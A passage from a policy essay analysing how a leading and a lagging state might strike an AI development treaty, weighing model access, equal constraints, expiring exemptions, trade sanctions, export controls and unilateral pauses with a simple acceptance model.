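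American companies would object that C could distil the model. Amodei's September essay urged Washington to crack down on alleged distillation by Chinese developers, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Access to the model therefore increases C's own capability, as well as letting it benefit from A's. This makes access a more valuable concession, and American developers would want their government to pay them for it.

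### Equal constraints and expiring exemptions

The leading state can also narrow the gap by limiting its own models. A treaty could bar A from using its exempt model for AI research or military planning, or limit how many chips may run it. The higher value of F in the example reflects this concession, and C then accepts at up to 81%. Pakistan's demand that a treaty cover existing stocks follows the same reasoning.

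Equal constraints make the world safer as well as fairer, so the main objectors would be A's developers, customers and armed forces. Compliance would be hard to prove. If C saw only an even chance of A complying, F would rise to 60 instead of 70, and C would accept only if p was below 69%. C may prefer simple limits on the number of chips to stricter limits on use that nobody can check.

An expiry date on the exemption would reassure C that it would be behind only temporarily. The parties could let A use its model freely for two or three years, then require A to withdraw it or pass the review that applies to new models. Smaller models should have caught up with much of A's advantage by then, which would limit A's loss. The safety risk is that A leaves the treaty shortly before the exemption ends, so the exemption needs to expire in stages and well before the treaty does.

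The NPT shows how states can lose the leverage that an expiry date gives them. When its 25-year term ended in 1995, the parties extended it indefinitely in return for promises including new principles for disarmament and stronger reviews. Many non-nuclear states have since complained that the nuclear powers did not keep their promises, but they can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. An AI exemption should end automatically unless C and the other lagging states agree to renew it. A would object to giving them that power, and might accept an independent review instead.

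### Pressure through trade

Concessions raise F, but a leading state can also raise K. Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal with China. A leading state could also threaten trade sanctions. In the example, sanctions that raised the cost of racing from 10 to 30 would make C accept at up to 81%, the same as constraints on A's models would.

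But China could retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes how China has reduced its dependence on the American market and has withheld critical minerals and magnets. If the threat failed and had to be carried out, American manufacturers and consumers would object to the cost, and allies that trade heavily with China might refuse to take part.

Export controls on chips are a narrower form of pressure. They make it harder for C to catch up, so they lower p as well as raising K. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes proposals to extend the American lead partly to gain leverage. But C might respond by building its own chip industry, which would improve its chances of catching up later and make its computing power harder to track. Bauschard also cites a 2025 warning that China might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were about to gain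 a lasting advantage, and export controls meant to bring C into negotiations could lead it to believe this.

Pressure is also less effective than concessions at making C comply after it has signed. If the sanctions end at signature, C still has the same reasons to train in secret. A could threaten to reimpose them for violations, but inspectors would have to detect those first. Access to a useful model is a better incentive to comply because it benefits C for as long as it remains a member, which gives C something to lose.

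The leading states could also show that they would make sacrifices themselves. Lifland suggests that the United States should pause AI research first, partly to signal to China that it is serious. Amodei has disclosed a smaller step. According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. That is short compared with an American lead of about seven months, and Anthropic had security problems to fix anyway. A longer pause would be more convincing, but the United States would lose part of its lead if China did not respond. The Center for American Progress points out that an agreement needs mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. A pause could at least show China that the United States believed its own warnings.

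If C is willing to bargain, A should offer constraints and an expiry date before it offers an allowance, because these improve the terms for C without adding another frontier model. But they may not be enough. If C put its chance of catching up at 90%, it would accept only if F exceeded 77, which even the constraints in the example would not achieve. A would then have to offer C access or an allowance, make the race costlier, or convince C that the danger is greater than it thought.
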